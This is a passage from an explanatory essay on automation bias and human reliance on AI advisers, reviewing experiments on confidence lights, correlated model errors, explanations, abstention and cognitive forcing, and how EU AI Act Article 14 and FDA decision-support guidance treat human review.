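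- **Green** means 100%, so all three models must be completely confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 50% and 40% average 60%, which gives a red light, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, which gives an orange one. One of the three raters is the model that wrote the recommendation, so only the other two are independent of it.

Advice that gets a red light can still be more likely right than wrong. Suppose the ratings are perfectly calibrated, and that out of 100 recommendations, 80 are rated 95% and 20 are rated 60%. The adviser is then right 88 times. All 20 of the lower-rated recommendations fall below 88% and get a red light. A doctor who dismissed them all would reject 12 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. In the trial, half of the recommendations contained errors, so a red light was probably a better reason for doubt than it would be in a clinic.

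The light may also have led doctors to reject some good advice, even though the overall score rose. Both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the scores don't show how much longer a visit would take if the doctor stopped to investigate each warning. Because the doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the light.

### When the models share a mistake

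The light fails when the raters make the same mistake as the adviser. If GPT-5.1 mistakes a rare disease for a common one, it will probably rate its own diagnosis highly, and the other two models may do the same. With ratings of 95%, 92% and 90%, the doctor would see an orange light beside a wrong answer.

Planted errors are an easier test than errors the model makes itself. GPT-5.1 had not made the mistakes in the edited recommendation, so it had a fair chance of detecting that something was wrong. The trial therefore shows that doctors can use a warning when one appears, but it is much weaker evidence that a warning will appear when the model makes the error.

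Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes shared errors to overlapping training texts and similar training goals, and warns that polling several models can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

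A second outside rater therefore adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as a maximum dose set in the pharmacy's software, would be less likely to miss those errors.

### Agreement that proves nothing

People may also read too much into agreement between an AI's verdicts. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on details such as mileage and age. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

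When the verdicts agreed, showing them made participants follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Showing them had almost no effect when they disagreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although all the verdicts came from one model and their agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. A doctor could treat a green light as confirmation in the same way.

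Across all the cars, people shown the separate verdicts followed correct advice about 5 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice about 6 points less often. They still made slightly more correct decisions, because most of the advice was correct. If they kept following and overriding advice at the same rates, the separate verdicts would lower their accuracy once the adviser was right less than about 55% of the time.

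### Explanations and evidence

The same experiment tested written explanations, with these results:

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small fall in the second row could easily be due to chance. The explanations helped overall, but mainly by making people follow the advice more often. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate verdicts made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, while someone who followed every suggestion would have been correct 75% of the time.

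In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, published in January 2026, 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A small Qwen model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. The team chose the claims so that half of the model's verdicts were wrong. Participants could check the verdict against two documents that the model had used, and then either use the verdict or ask for more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

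Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. They used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither. These differences were not statistically significant. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment and adds a separate test of over-trust, which also found no significant difference.

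The documents mattered more to participants, who said they had used them in 67.8% of their decisions. But 83% of participants who got no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people evidently read the explanation instead of opening all the documents.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to evaluate the AI successfully, but their experiment can't establish this because everyone had that access. It does show that certainty figures can mislead people. The model was wrong equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low, yet people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others. There were only four claims of each kind, so their content may explain part of the gap.

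Checking took time and led participants to send about a quarter of the correct verdicts for more research. The session took an average of 30 minutes, or almost four minutes per claim including the questionnaires. At that rate, an official would need about two and a half hours to check 40 claims in a consultant's report.

Explanations work best when they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-trust only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. Suppose the adviser forecasts 2,400 pupils and explains that this assumes 8,000 homes with an average of 0.3 pupils each. The official can compare the number of homes with the building permits, and the 0.3 with the average in the city's existing districts. If the adviser instead explains that similar districts have seen strong demand, the forecast sounds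 better supported, but she has nothing to check.

Sources sometimes help in the same way. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But Warren and colleagues point out that in one such experiment, the researchers had vetted the sources for quality, and people clicked on them only 22 to 28% of the time. Nobody vets an ordinary adviser's sources this way, and the skin doctors in the CORA study often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

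### Declining to answer

An AI that stays silent when it is unsure gives people less bad advice to follow, but its silence may also change how they treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment in which 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's response, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

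One group got advice on every question. The other group had read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and on two questions, which the researchers had chosen at random, the AI displayed "No advice available." Both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's answer.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among roughly the 30% of participants with the highest self-ratings, acceptance rose from 38.2% with an AI that always answered to 53.3% with one that sometimes declined. Among the others, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who feel competent get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment, and that fewer recommendations reduce this burden.

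Another explanation is that the AI that always answered was more annoying. Each question had two equally good options, and on two of the middle questions this AI recommended switching even to people who had already chosen well. People who knew their choice was good might have stopped listening. The researchers included this advice because a selective adviser would leave it out, but including it makes it harder to judge the effect of silence alone.

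All the advice in the experiment was right, so the results measure acceptance and not over-trust. They can still give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an adviser disagrees with its users on 100 questions and is right on 85 of them. A more cautious version declines to answer 20 of these questions, on 10 of which it would have been wrong. It then gives 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If people accept wrong advice as often as the participants accepted right advice, the results are:

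| | Always answers | Sometimes declines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by self-rated experts | 6 | 3 |
| Right answers accepted by self-rated experts | 32 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted by others | 11 | 3 |
| Right answers accepted by others | 62 | 51 |

The self-rated experts gain in both respects. The others avoid eight wrong answers but miss eleven right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The calculation also assumes that the adviser can identify its own doubtful answers, and current models vary widely in this ability.

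### Answering before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. AI researchers borrowed the idea under the name "cognitive forcing". One method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such methods reduced over-trust more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

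Later results are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that answering first made no clear difference to primary care doctors' final accuracy. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to LLMs, cites work suggesting that forcing methods can make automation bias worse. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from tasks with one question and one answer. A doctor who discusses a case with a chatbot over twenty messages has no obvious point at which to commit to an answer.

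Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a person switched to the AI's answer fell by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37% chance at 4 and 25% at 5. This is useful if confident people are usually right, but otherwise the AI has least influence on the people who most need correcting. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better by seeing it at once.

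The method also makes people do the whole task before getting help, so an adviser can save them much less time. A private first answer is probably better than a public one, because the Kenyan officers found it awkward to take back a plan they had already explained to a patient.

### General disclaimers

The simplest remedy for over-trust is a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. Users can easily ignore it, and published measurements of its effect on decisions are hard to find. The closest evidence is from *Is That Clear?*, which reports that people rely less on an LLM's answers when it expresses doubt in the first person. This finding may not apply to a permanent notice, because the notice appears under every answer, while expressions of doubt can be limited to shaky ones.

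A disclaimer that made people follow advice less often could therefore do harm. If one had made people in the used-car experiment follow right and wrong advice alike 10 percentage points less often, they would have made 7.5 more mistakes per 100 cars by rejecting right advice and 2.5 fewer by rejecting wrong advice, because three-quarters of the advice was right and there were only two possible answers.

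The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy in the Lahore trial was a more informative disclaimer, but the trial didn't test it separately from the light. Tromsø's experience isn't encouraging either, because the city's AI policy already contained such a warning.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

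The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (Leaseurope).

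A diagnostic adviser sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. A general chatbot that suggests a school and a bus line to a city official is probably not a high-risk system, but software that controls the city's water supply might be.

### What the US requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version dated January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

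To qualify, software must meet four criteria. Among other things, it must advise health professionals, which excludes chatbots for patients, and it must not analyze medical images (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The fourth criterion matters most for over-trust. The software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software to diagnose or choose a treatment (Covington, 2026).

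The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and what its known limitations are. The software should also point out missing or unusual data about the patient (CITI Program).

The FDA reasons that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially in urgent situations, when they have no time to examine the basis for them. Lawyers disagree about whether software for urgent decisions is always regulated as a device. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* states that it still is. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording that would have automatically excluded such software from exemption, and that what remains may be an oversight. In its reading, the FDA will now consider time pressure when it decides whether a professional can really review the advice.

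### Does a duty to review assume too much?

The experiments support part of the FDA's reasoning, namely that time and having something to check both matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify.

These studies give less support to the idea that professionals who can see the basis for a suggestion will catch its errors. The health workers in Kano followed harmful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions sharply lowered the accuracy of even experienced radiologists. The skin doctors did better, at least when no source misled them.

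A further difficulty with LLMs, Sun warns, is that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its decision. A doctor who reviews such an explanation isn't reviewing the real basis for the decision, but she can still check the recommendation against the patient's test results or a guideline. The law ought to make that kind of check easy.

The EU and US rules depend to different degrees on a reviewer's ability to catch the AI's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, which include standards for accuracy and testing. Those requirements make errors rarer even if the reviewer misses some. In the US, a professional's ability to review the advice is one of the conditions that exempt the software from the FDA's device rules. If she can't catch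 its mistakes, the patient may be protected by neither her review nor those rules.

Human review is useful even if reviewers miss most errors. A doctor may know that her patient can't afford a drug or won't take it, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Reviewers also catch some mistakes, which is worthwhile, but a hospital can't rely on them to catch every one. If they override wrong advice about 40% of the time, roughly as in the used-car experiment, they will miss about six errors in ten.

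Regulators could replace this assumption with a measurement by requiring a company to test its adviser on the model's own errors, with the people who will use it and in the time they normally have. The company would report the adoption and resistance rates along with the model's accuracy. If doctors resisted only a third of the wrong advice, the regulator could require a more accurate model, a second check, or a narrower use. A city could ask for the same figures before buying an adviser for its planners, since neither Article 14 nor the FDA is likely to protect its residents from planning errors such as an undersized sewer main.
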